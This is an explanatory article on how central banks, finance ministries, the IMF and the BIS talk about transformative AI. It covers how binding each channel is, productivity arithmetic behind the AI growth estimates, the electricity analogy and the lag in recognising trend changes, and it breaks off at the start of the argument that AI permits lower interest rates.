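# How central banks and finance ministries have communicated about transformative AI

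## Who speaks for economic policy, and how AI entered their speeches

Central banks and finance ministries run most of a modern country's economic policy. Central banks set short-term interest rates, while finance ministries tax, spend and borrow. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) advise them and publish analysis that officials everywhere read. All of them now discuss artificial intelligence in speeches, minutes, press conferences, reports and budgets, and their officials disagree about how it will affect prices, jobs, growth and interest rates. They also have to decide how to address the possibility that AI will change the economy as thoroughly as steam power and factories did.

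Talk matters more in economic policy than in most fields. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, once joked that "monetary policy is 98 percent talk and 2 percent action". *Mapping the Space of Central Bankers' Ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025), a study of central bank speeches, quotes the line at the start. A central bank directly controls only the interest rate on very short loans. The rate on a thirty-year mortgage, or on a ten-year loan to build a data centre, depends mostly on where lenders expect that short rate to go over the following years, which they judge largely by listening to officials. So a governor who announces that AI has raised how fast the economy can grow without pushing up inflation can change the cost of borrowing today, whether or not AI has had a measurable effect yet.

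### The institutions

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The committee has nineteen participants when there are no vacancies: seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Twelve of the nineteen vote at any one meeting. Congress has given the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and the FOMC defines stable prices as 2 percent inflation. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets rates for the euro area, puts price stability first, and the Bank of England and the Bank of Canada also aim for 2 percent inflation. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, and the Bank of England supervises insurers as well. Central bankers first had to deal with AI largely as supervisors.

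A finance ministry (the Treasury in the United States and Britain, the Department of Finance in Canada) belongs to the elected government. It prepares the budget, which needs an assumption about growth over the next several years, and that assumption can include the expected effects of AI. Finance ministers are also politicians whose governments want AI companies to invest at home, so their enthusiasm for AI is weaker evidence about the economy than the same enthusiasm from a central banker, whose job doesn't include attracting investment.

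The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, reviews its member countries' economies, usually once a year, and publishes forecasts for the world economy. The BIS, in Basel, belongs to central banks. It manages some of their reserves, hosts the committees that write international banking rules and employs a large staff of economists. It does not set any country's interest rate. Both work on AI mainly by persuasion.

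### How far the different channels bind

The weight of an official's statement about AI depends on where it appears. The channels below are ordered from those that commit an institution most to those that commit it least. Most of the examples come from the FOMC's meeting of 9 and 10 December 2025, as recorded in the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2025).

The rate statement, the short text that a central bank releases with its decision, comes first. At the Fed, the committee votes on it. In December 2025 nine members voted to cut the target range to between 3½ and 3¾ percent, two dissented because they wanted no cut, and one dissented because he wanted a larger one. The Fed printed all twelve names. A rate statement also includes whatever the committee is willing to tell the public about its future decisions, which economists call forward guidance. In December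 the committee promised only to "carefully assess incoming data" before changing rates again. The statement did not mention AI.

Before the December meeting, each FOMC participant submitted projections of the most likely outcomes for growth, unemployment and inflation in each year from 2025 to 2028 and over the longer run. Each participant assumed that interest rates would follow the path he or she considered right, so the projections are at most nineteen individual views, not a joint plan. At the ECB, staff economists produce the forecast, while the Bank of England's rate-setting committee has long published one as its own. Numerical forecasts are more definite than verbal descriptions, so an official who believes that AI will transform growth has to decide whether to include that effect in the growth figure.

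Minutes rank below projections because they report a discussion. The committee approves them by vote, though, so its members cannot easily disown them. The Fed generally publishes them three weeks after the decision, according to the release accompanying its *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, December 9–10, 2025* (2025). In the minutes, "members" are the twelve voters, while "participants" are everyone with a seat at the discussion. The drafters show how many people held a view with words such as "a couple", "a few", "several", "some", "many" and "most" instead of numbers.

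Institutions publish official reports, such as the BIS's *Annual Economic Report* and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, under their own names after senior people clear the text. They commit themselves to an analysis, which they can revise the following year without embarrassment.

At the press conference after a policy meeting, a central bank's chair or governor reports for the committee. At a university or an industry conference, the same person speaks more freely, and listeners have to guess how many colleagues would agree. A speech by any other rate-setter represents only one vote, or none if the speaker is a regional Fed president who does not currently have a vote.

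Staff papers rank lowest as statements of an institution's views. Park and colleagues' study of speeches appeared in the BIS's working paper series, and one of its authors, Hyun Song Shin, then led the institution's economics work. Even so, it carries two disclaimers saying that the views are the authors' own. A newspaper that writes "the BIS warns" based on a working paper is mistaken, and this is an easy mistake to make with AI papers.

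Among finance ministries' communications, the budget and the forecast behind it carry the most weight, because a legislature votes on the budget and government spending follows from it. National AI strategies and ministers' speeches carry much less.

Park and colleagues cite Ahrens and co-authors (2025), who found that markets' reaction to a speech depends on the speaker's position, so rank matters to investors too. But texts that carry little commitment can still have influence. An idea often moves from a staff paper to one governor's speech and then into the minutes, so someone who read only rate statements would learn of it last.

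### The economic vocabulary

Officials discuss AI using a few technical terms for economic quantities, and several of their disagreements are about which of these quantities AI will change, and when.

*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machinery, software and buildings to work with, or because the economy gets more out of the same labour and capital. Economists call the latter part *total factor productivity*. The standard accounting rule is that

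growth of labour productivity = growth of total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked).

Suppose that capital's share is one third, that capital per hour grows by 3 percent a year and that total factor productivity grows by 0.5 percent. Labour productivity then grows by 1.5 percent. If data centre construction doubled the growth of capital per hour to 6 percent, labour productivity growth would rise to 2.5 percent, even if AI had not raised total factor productivity growth at all. Fast productivity growth during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence on its own that AI is working.

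*Potential output* is the most an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. Its growth rate is roughly the growth in the hours people are willing to work plus the growth in labour productivity. If hours grow by 0.5 percent and productivity by 1.5 percent, potential output grows by 2 percent. If AI added a percentage point to that, the economy could grow by 3 percent with no more inflation than before. Nobody can observe potential output directly, so it has to be estimated. At the December 2025 meeting, Federal Reserve staff raised their growth forecast a little, in part because they expected potential output to grow somewhat faster.

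The *neutral rate* is the interest rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and it too has to be estimated. If it is 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, a central bank that sets its rate at 4 percent is restraining the economy. If AI raises the neutral rate to 2 percent, for example because firms are borrowing heavily to build computing capacity, the same 4 percent no longer restrains the economy. A committee that has not noticed the change will think its policy is tighter than it is.

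A *baseline* is the path an institution treats as most likely and builds its projections on. A *scenario* is a path that economists work out to study its consequences, without claiming it is the most likely one. An institution can publish a dramatic AI scenario and an unremarkable baseline on the same day, but its policy follows the baseline.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most of the work that people are now paid for. Income per person in Britain had grown very slowly for centuries before the industrial revolution, but by the mid-nineteenth century it was growing by something like 1 percent a year, and most workers had left farming. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, is one that many industries adopt and that changes how they work. An official who calls AI a general-purpose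 technology is saying that it matters a good deal, but not whether people will still do most of the paid work in twenty years. Any finance minister would welcome an extra half percentage point of yearly productivity growth, but most people who write about transformative AI have in mind growth several times faster than today's.

*Capability growth*, or how fast AI systems become able to do harder and longer tasks, is separate from how fast firms adopt them. It concerns the work of AI laboratories, and central banks have far more experience measuring adoption.

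### From supervision to interest rates

Financial supervisors were dealing with AI years before rate-setters were. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, published a report on AI and machine learning in financial services in 2017. In November 2018 Lael Brainard, then a Fed governor, gave a speech on what the Fed was learning about AI in finance. She focused on lenders' use of models that were hard to explain, and on whether existing rules on model risk covered them. These questions concern how banks behave and have no bearing on the right level of interest rates.

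The first counts of such remarks came from Prattle, a company that scored central bank texts by machine for investors. Its founder, Evan Schnidman, presented work on central banks' mentions of AI at a workshop that Mishra, Clark and Perrault summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). Stanford University's *AI Index 2021* then published Prattle's figures, which covered ten years of minutes, policy papers, press releases and speeches from 16 central banks. Mentions of AI rose to a peak of 1,020 in 2019, then fell sharply in 2020, which the Index attributed to the pandemic. Over the previous five years, the Fed, Norway's Norges Bank and the ECB had mentioned AI most.

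A total of a thousand mentions is hard to interpret. One long report on machine learning in credit scoring could supply dozens, and because central banks publish more text every year, the total would tend to rise even if interest per page stayed the same. The editors introduced the figures with a passage on central banks' own use of AI for forecasting, risk management and supervision, which suggests that many of the mentions were about those uses. The counts are decent evidence that central bankers had noticed AI by 2019, but not that any of them had connected it with inflation or growth.

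The BIS study takes a better approach by examining what speeches are *about*. Park and colleagues collected 19,742 speeches in English, given by almost 1,000 officials from more than 100 central banks between January 1997 and March 2025. The ECB and the Fed account for about a quarter of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, summarized each speech in bullet points. A second model turned each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for speeches with similar content. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and ran a clustering program, which finds dense groups of speeches and leaves the rest unassigned. They did not specify the topics in advance. The main analysis covers 40 major central banks, and a group needed at least 50 speeches to count as a topic.

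The program found 49 topics, none with AI in its label. The topics include climate change, Islamic finance, money laundering, diversity, and the replacement of Libor, an interest-rate benchmark that regulators retired. When the researchers ran the ECB's speeches separately, with the threshold lowered to 30, they got 20 topics, which included climate risk and the digital euro but again not AI.

The lack of an AI group does not mean that central bankers were ignoring AI in early 2025, because the method puts each speech in one group or in none. A speech on payments with five paragraphs on machine learning goes under payments, and a speech on Canadian productivity that ends with AI probably goes under Canada, because speeches cluster most strongly by country. The result does show that, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, there was no dense group of fifty or more speeches mainly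 about AI. Climate change, a subject at least as far from the traditional business of interest rates, had long had such a group. Park, Pérez-Cruz and Shin add, in a shorter account for the European research network SUERF, that speeches in other languages and remarks through other channels may be under-represented. The bullet-point step also deliberately removes disclaimers, which matters to anyone studying how officials hedge.

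Feldkircher and co-authors (2025) also sorted central bank speeches by topic. They looked for broad themes, traced how these changed over time and examined which central banks lead on which subjects, according to Park and colleagues. AI is a new and still small subject, so even a thorough study of broad themes would tend to count it under payments, supervision or the general economic outlook.

New topics can appear in speeches quickly. Park and colleagues found few speeches about data and statistics before April 2004, when Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the ECB, gave one on their importance; after that the subject recurs. They suggest that a single speech can set off a wider discussion, but concede in the SUERF piece that their method cannot establish that Trichet's did. The same caution will apply to any speech later credited with starting the discussion of AI.

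The nearest thing to a turning point in the official literature on AI was the BIS's *Annual Economic Report* of June 2024, which included a chapter on AI's effects on the economy and the implications for central banks. Part of the chapter was still about supervision, covering how AI changes payments, lending, insurance and asset management, and how it helps both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Another part covered central banks' own use of AI, and in it the BIS economists urged them to pool data and models. The new element was the macroeconomic analysis, which treated AI as something that alters output, employment and inflation, and that rate-setters therefore have to take into account.

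The chapter's central simulation examined how expectations affect the timing of AI's impact on inflation. AI lets firms produce more, which pushes prices down. It also makes households and firms richer in the future, and if they expect this, they spend more now, which pushes prices up. When people in the model do not anticipate the gains, AI lowers inflation at first and raises demand only later. When they do, inflation rises immediately. AI can therefore call for lower or higher interest rates depending on what people expect of it, a result that underlies much of the argument among officials since. As an official report, the chapter also carries considerably more authority than the working paper the same group of economists had published on the subject a few months earlier.

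The minutes of the Federal Reserve's December 2025 FOMC meeting mention AI in three places. Two are in the opening briefing by the manager of the Fed's market operations, who linked AI to swings in technology shares and said large technology companies were relying increasingly on debt to pay for AI equipment. The third is in the policymakers' own discussion, where "a number of participants" thought that faster productivity growth, "possibly reflecting increasing use of AI", could raise growth without adding to price pressures and could also hold back job creation. They added that it might be hard to tell at the time whether such a change was structural or a temporary effect of the business cycle. The section in which voting members explain the rate cut does not mention AI.

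Nine months later, AI came up in more of the market briefing. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), for the meeting of 15 and 16 September, mentions AI three times by the end of the manager's remarks on shares and the dollar, compared with twice in the equivalent part of the December text. The manager reported that market commentators cited competition for capital from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure as one reason for higher yields on US government bonds. Another mention concerned the debt of "hyperscalers", the handful of companies that run the largest data centres, on which investors were still demanding a wide margin over government bonds. In December, the briefing had linked AI to share prices and corporate debt, which are less closely tied to monetary policy than government bond yields.

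Three against two is a small difference, and counting words can miss indirect references to AI. Kevin Warsh, who took over as Fed chair in May 2026, opened his press conference on 28 October by reviewing the state of the economy. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) records him saying that high-tech investment was "leading the acceleration" in business spending and that the committee had discussed "fast-moving changes in technology". Few listeners can have doubted that he meant AI, but a search for "AI" would find neither phrase.

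### "Super Intelligence" in American documents

Since autumn 2026, there has been another reason a search for "AI" can miss relevant US government documents. On 29 September, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published the same day in The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It applies from then on, so statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents keep the old name until someone amends them.

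Trump's stated reason for the change was that the technology had outgrown its name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's claim that today's systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". But the order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the existing federal statute already counts as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. That includes a bank's fraud filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition.

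AI companies and researchers use "superintelligence", usually one word in lower case, for something different, a still hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. An American official who praises the contribution of Super Intelligence to productivity may be talking about office software, and that praise alone is not a forecast of such a system. The capital letters don't show which sense a speaker means, so a reader should assume the stronger one only if the surrounding sentences refer to abilities beyond human ones.

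In economic policy, the phrase "Super Intelligence" appears first in official names. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sits on a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Usage elsewhere is inconsistent. Giella found a State Department page that presents an initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times further down. The FOMC's September minutes, which the Fed released on 7 October, eight days after the signing, still use "artificial intelligence (AI)". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Foreign central banks, the IMF and the BIS are under no instruction from Washington. Anyone comparing American documents from before and after 29 September 2026 has to search for both terms.

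## The view that AI will raise productivity gradually

Most officials who have spoken at length about AI and growth broadly agree that AI is becoming a general-purpose technology and will raise output per hour worked. They expect the gains to take years to appear in national statistics, because firms have to reorganize their work before a new technology makes them more productive. An official with this view can be very impressed by AI and still leave next year's growth forecast almost unchanged.

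### Electricity and the factory floor

Mary Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in *The AI Moment?*, a speech to a Silicon Valley business group, that "transformations take time". Her main example was electricity. The scientists Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry independently worked on electromagnetic induction, the use of magnets to generate electric current, around 1830, but electricity took nearly a hundred years to transform the American economy and speed up its productivity growth. Inventors had to develop the light bulb and a practical motor, and builders had to lay out a grid that reached enough homes and businesses to make the investment worthwhile.

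Even then, many factories gained little at first. A steam-powered factory ran on one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine, so the machines had to stand along the shafts. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own small motor, known as unit drive, which let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work.

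Daly thinks that many firms are still at the one-big-motor stage with AI. Lenders use it to review documents and check finished loan applications, which saves time and money but leaves the process of making a loan much as it was. She leaves open whether the next stage will come. Generative AI may be too new to have changed much, or it may be useful without ever causing firms to reorganize on a large scale.

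Reorganizing also lowers output before it raises it. Philip Lane (2026), the ECB's chief economist, cited this pattern in his speech *AI and the euro area economy*, using the name that Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists gave it, the "Productivity J-Curve". Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign its work around AI. Its output falls by about 5 percent while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls too. The redesigned process is a valuable asset, but statisticians mostly don't record it as investment. Once the process is in use, output rises, and the firm looks as if it had suddenly become more productive.

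The expected wait depends partly on when one starts counting. Daly starts with the research of the 1940s and 1950s, about seventy years before ChatGPT. When she asked herself whether AI needs as long as electricity did, she answered, "Maybe, but we are already well into it." On electricity's timetable, the boom would then arrive around 2050. Joachim Nagel (2026), president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, also cited computers. People had been able to buy personal computers for over two decades when productivity growth surged in the late 1990s. A similar lag after ChatGPT's release would put the AI boom in the mid-2040s. Two technologies are a weak basis for a forecast, and Nagel thinks the lag could be considerably shorter this time, since more than 1.2 billion people used AI tools within three years.

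Lane also sees reasons why the productivity gains from AI could come sooner. He cited a study of hundreds of technologies, which found that the lag between invention and adoption has shrunk in recent decades, and noted that firms can run AI on computers and software they already have. So even among officials who use the electricity comparison, few expect AI to take as long as electricity did.

The Bank of Canada is less sure what kind of technology AI is, but it has gone further in acting on the gradual view. *Canada will have to wait for AI productivity boost*, by Hemmadi, reported that the Bank's governor, Tiff Macklem, told a Toronto conference in September 2024 that AI's full effect on productivity "will play out over many years". In *AI is knocking* (2026), a speech from May, the Bank's external deputy governor, Michelle Alexopoulos, said that AI has many features of a general-purpose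 technology but not yet all of them. It might spread through the whole economy, as computers did, or level off as a powerful tool for particular tasks. About 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI in 2025, up from 3 percent in 2022. Alexopoulos also said that the Bank already includes "limited gains" from AI in its projections and estimates of potential output.

That is a bigger commitment than the rest of her speech, because a central bank judges inflation pressure by comparing actual output with potential. If the Bank allowed for 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year and AI added 0.8, its estimate of potential output would be about 2 percent too low after three years, and it would mistake healthy growth for overheating. If it allowed for 0.8 and AI added 0.1, it would make the opposite mistake and let inflation rise.

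### Noticing the change as it happens

Avoiding either mistake is hard because changes in productivity growth become clear in the statistics only slowly. John Williams (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called this "the recognition problem" in a speech in Reykjavík, *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. American productivity grew by around 3 percent a year from the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s and again from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and by about 1½ percent a year the rest of the time. The two rates are easy to tell apart only in hindsight, because growth over a single year has ranged from minus 2 to 7 percent and statisticians later revise the figures.

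The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, for example, lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth only gradually through most of the 1970s and then cut it sharply in 1979, many years after the slowdown had begun. Professional forecasters were also several years late in fully recognizing the changes of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s. Williams does not blame them. A standard statistical method for separating signal from noise, the Kalman filter, produces estimates that moved about as slowly as theirs. In its simplest form the rule is

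new estimate = old estimate + gain × (latest figure − old estimate),

where the gain is a fraction that gets smaller as the data get noisier.

Suppose a forecaster estimates growth at 1.5 percent and each year revises the estimate by one fifth of the gap between it and the latest figure (an illustrative fraction, not Williams's). If true growth jumped to 3 percent and every year's figure came in at exactly 3, the estimate would be 1.8 percent after one year, about 2.2 after three and 2.5 after five. Real data fluctuate, so the forecaster would have even less confidence.

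Slow recognition also changes how the economy behaves. Williams simulated a lasting rise in productivity growth in the New York Fed's model of the American economy. If everyone in the model recognizes the change at once, people feel richer, consume more and work less, and investment drops sharply, which is not what happened in past productivity booms. If they recognize it gradually, consumption and investment both grow faster, and falling business costs hold inflation down for longer. Williams declined to speculate about AI, but his argument implies that if AI had begun to speed up trend productivity growth in 2025, officials relying on national statistics would probably not be sure of it before the end of the decade.

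Daly addresses the problem by looking below the national totals, as Alan Greenspan did when he chaired the Fed in the 1990s. The official figures showed little productivity growth from computers, but companies were telling him about smaller warehouse stocks and trucks that made fewer empty trips. He concluded that the economy could grow faster without inflation, so interest rates did not need to rise. Officials who want lower rates now cite this precedent. Statisticians later revised the data and found that productivity growth had picked up before 1995.

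### The arithmetic behind the estimates

Officials who estimate AI's contribution to productivity mostly multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the percentage it saves on those costs. If tasks that make up 10 percent of costs become 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 2 percent fewer resources, which is a gain of about 2 percent in total factor productivity. To get the figures for AI, economists estimate which tasks it can help with, how many of those are worth automating, and how much a firm saves on each.

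*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an IMF working paper, sets out the inputs that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used for the United States. Occupations that AI could substantially affect account for 20 percent of wages. Only 23 percent of the tasks in those occupations would be profitable to automate within ten years, so AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046). Firms save 27 percent of labour costs on the affected tasks, which reduces total labour costs by 1.2 percent (0.046 × 0.27 = 0.0124).

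Acemoglu's published estimate is about 0.7 percent, not 1.24 percent, presumably because the 27 percent applies only to wages, while tasks also use equipment and buildings. If wages are 57 percent of costs, the product falls to 0.0124 × 0.57 = 0.007. This explanation is probably right, because the same 57 percent also makes the inputs of a rival estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel match its result. Spread over ten years, 0.7 percent adds 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, which is too little to detect.

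Doubling any one of Acemoglu's three inputs doubles the answer, to 1.4 percent. Doubling all three multiplies it by eight.

| | Acemoglu | All three inputs doubled | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 46% | 50% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 54% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs (inferred) | 57% | 57% | 57% |
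| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The most pessimistic of the well-known estimates and the more optimistic ones come from the same formula. Aghion and Bunel's estimates run from 0.7 to 12.4 percent over ten years, a range that includes Acemoglu's estimate at its low end.

Official figures also look more different than they are because some refer to total factor productivity and others to labour productivity. Labour productivity rises by more, since firms invest more when returns improve. In the model that Cerutti and colleagues used, a 2.4 percent gain in world total factor productivity over ten years raises world output by nearly 4 percent. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, estimate that AI adds 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to total factor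 productivity growth in the United States. Nagel quoted 0.8 to 1.3 points from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but for labour productivity in the G7 countries, and only if firms adopt AI rapidly. For comparison, he said that information technology added 0.7 points a year in the United States during the late-1990s boom.

Coverage of these forecasts also switches between yearly and ten-year figures. Lane said in a speech that AI might add around 0.2 percentage points a year to euro-area total factor productivity growth if it spreads as slowly as earlier technologies, and 0.3 to 0.4 if it spreads faster. Canepa, covering the speech for Reuters, reported an increase of more than 4 percentage points over the next decade. Both describe the same ECB staff scenarios, but a reader who saw only the ten-year figure might expect a boom.

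### The IMF's range

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026) gives the most widely quoted official estimate, that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, depending on how fast firms adopt it and how well countries prepare. The IMF lists this as an upside risk to its forecast. The baseline of 3.3 percent growth in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2027 leaves out this gain but already counts some of the boost from technology investment.

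Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, has mostly used the top of the range. In February, she said in Georgieva (2026), *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Enhancing Countries' Preparedness*, that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth, enough to lift it above its pre-pandemic pace. In India she left out the "up to", saying "We say 0.8 per cent," according to The Pioneer's *AI could lift global growth by 0.8%, says IMF Chief*. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, gave a lower estimate of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year in an interview reported by the Lokmat Times, an Indian newspaper, but noted that some projections are higher.

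The January *Update* does not show the calculation behind the 0.8 figure. The closest published basis for the IMF's numbers is the model of Cerutti and colleagues, in which AI raises world output over ten years by 1.3 percent in a cautious case and by nearly 4 percent in an optimistic one. Those gains come to 0.13 and 0.4 points a year, which is almost exactly Gourinchas's range, and the higher number is half of Georgieva's 0.8. The researchers started from earlier IMF simulations for Britain and scaled the productivity gain for each region by the share of its workers in jobs that AI could affect and by an index of its digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and capacity for innovation. They then divided each region's gain among three broad sectors according to exposure.

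*Artificial intelligence and Europe's growth potential*, from the United Nations' information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), reports an IMF estimate that AI would raise Europe's productivity by about 1.1 percent over five years. IMF economists used Acemoglu's framework but replaced his American inputs with European data on adoption and exposure. When they kept his adoption rates and cost savings and changed only the structure of the economy, they got 0.8 percent.

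The officials who make the electricity argument most fully work in North America and the euro area. The central banks of Japan, China, India, South Korea, Australia and Singapore may not agree with them, and some may have reason not to. Cerutti and colleagues estimated that, in the optimistic case, AI would raise output over ten years by 3.5 percent in China and about 5.5 percent in the United States. Their estimate for China is lower because it has more factory work and fewer office jobs. They acknowledged that it may be too low if AI also improves robots and other machines. Lane pointed to China's intensive drive to spread AI across its economy, and warned that a productivity gap could open between China and Europe.

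### What the productivity data show so far

In July 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis wrote in *AI and Productivity* that US total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. That figure is adjusted for how hard firms are running their existing staff and machines, so that using them more intensively doesn't count as a productivity gain.

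If AI were already adding 0.8 points a year, other factors would have had to subtract about 0.7, so it is unlikely that a large AI boom had arrived by early 2026. A gradual boom would be hard to distinguish from none, because a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points would be too small to detect in the noise that Williams described. Statisticians may also revise the figure, as they did the figures for the 1990s.

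The St. Louis economists also used a language model to classify passages about productivity in about 490,000 transcripts of American companies' earnings calls. By the end of 2025, around 15 percent of those passages mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95 percent of the AI passages referred to future gains, compared with about three quarters of the others, and the researchers found the same tilt toward the future in both 2023 and 2025. Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors about gains they have already made, so this is decent evidence that most companies had few to report.

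Lane said in March 2026 that productivity growth in the euro area was still relatively sluggish and that AI's aggregate effects were limited and uncertain. He cited a study of firms in the European Union in which those that adopted AI became 4 percent more productive. By a rough calculation, if only the 7 percent of euro-area firms that use AI significantly made this gain, and they were of average size, aggregate productivity would rise once, by about 0.3 percent, which might not be visible in national statistics. If the two thirds of firms whose employees use AI at all made the same gain, the rise would be about 2.7 percent, which national statistics would probably show.

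AI already shows up clearly in investment. Nagel put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at around 1 percentage point. The IMF's figure for the first three quarters was much smaller, at 0.3 points, but it counted only the pickup in technology spending. Both figures measure company spending on building AI, which would have raised GDP that year even if the data centres had stood idle.

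### Whether better AI would speed things up

All of these estimates share a weakness, because they use evidence about AI from around 2023 to forecast the next decade. Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks comes from an assessment of what language models could do, first published in 2023. Aghion and Bunel took their cost savings from experiments published the same year. In one of these, ChatGPT cut the time that professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent. In another, which Lane also cited, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour. Using these results to forecast the years to 2035 means assuming that AI in 2035 will be about as capable as it was in 2023.

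The doubling exercise shows how much this could matter. A more capable model can do more tasks and saves more on each, and if its price also falls, more of those tasks are worth automating. Progress in AI therefore raises all three inputs together, so their product grows much faster than any one of them. ECB staff allowed for a little of this in two of the four scenarios that Lane presented, where the exposed share of the economy rises by ten percentage points over the decade but the saving per task stays at 40 percent. In the model that Cerutti and colleagues used, three quarters of the productivity gain arrives in the first five years and a quarter in the next five, which is very different from what would happen if AI kept improving quickly.

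Officials also sometimes describe AI's abilities in ways that their own examples contradict. Nagel said that large language models "cannot reason in a human sense" but predict likely sequences of words. Later in the same speech he warned about Mythos, an Anthropic model that appears able to find and exploit security flaws in banks' software quickly. Whether or not that ability counts as reasoning, no 2023 trial of writing assistants measured it.

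The formula also leaves out AI's effect on research. It measures a one-off gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. If AI also speeds up research, new technologies arrive faster and growth may stay higher. A one-off gain of 7 percent makes people 7 percent richer in both 2036 and 2066, while an extra half point of growth every year makes them only 5 percent richer in 2036 but 22 percent richer in 2066. Lane said that AI would have its greatest impact if it raised the pace of innovation, and he cited recent work on when automated research could produce explosive growth. But he expects that debate to stay open for a long time, and he spent the rest of his speech on the shorter run.

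Defenders of the gradual view reply that the pace of adoption determines how fast productivity rises, however quickly laboratories improve AI. An IMF account of a workshop on AI lists as obstacles shortages of electricity and data centres, slow-moving organizations, and tasks that require someone to be physically present. Some of these obstacles would remain even with better models. According to Nagel, a new data centre in Dublin or Frankfurt can wait three to five years for a power connection.

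Lane added the "weakest link" argument. Suppose that AI does half of all work at no cost and people must still do the other half. Even if everyone moves into the second half, output can only double, no matter how good AI becomes at the first. The argument is sound, but it isn't enough to support the official numbers, because doubling output over thirty years would add about 2.3 points a year to growth, nearly three times the top of the IMF's range. To forecast less than one point, officials must also assume that AI will take over a much smaller share of work or will do so very slowly.

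The evidence on speed is mixed. The share of euro-area employees who use AI at work rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, while personal computers and the internet took about a decade to reach similar levels. Yet only 7 percent of firms use AI significantly, and the history of electricity suggests that the large gains come from significant use. If the other firms are waiting for managers to redesign the work, better models will help only a little, and the comparison with electricity holds. If they are waiting for AI that can do whole jobs reliably, adoption will rise as AI improves, and the lag could shrink quickly. The Bank of Canada reports that many Canadian businesses that don't use AI said their workers lack the skills or the technology does not yet meet their needs, which supports both explanations.

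## The view that AI will make room for lower interest rates

Some of the most senior US economic officials expect AI to expand what the American economy can produce so quickly that inflation falls, which would let the Federal Reserve set lower interest rates than it otherwise could. Kevin Warsh argued this for months before he became Fed chair in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued it since at least July 2025, and still did in September 2026, after the Fed under Warsh had raised rates.

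### From productivity to prices to interest rates

The argument begins with unit labour cost, which is what a firm pays its workers for each unit they produce. It equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, so, to a close approximation,

growth of unit labour cost = wage growth − productivity growth.

Suppose a firm pays $40 an hour and each worker makes ten units an hour, so each unit costs $4.00 in wages. The next year, wages rise by 4 percent, to $41.60. If productivity has grown by 1.5 percent, each worker makes 10.15 units an hour and the labour cost of each unit rises by 2.5 percent, to about $4.10. If productivity has grown by 3 percent, each worker makes 10.3 units an hour and the labour cost rises by only 1 percent, to about $4.04. Firms that add the same margin to their costs as before would raise prices by 2.5 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

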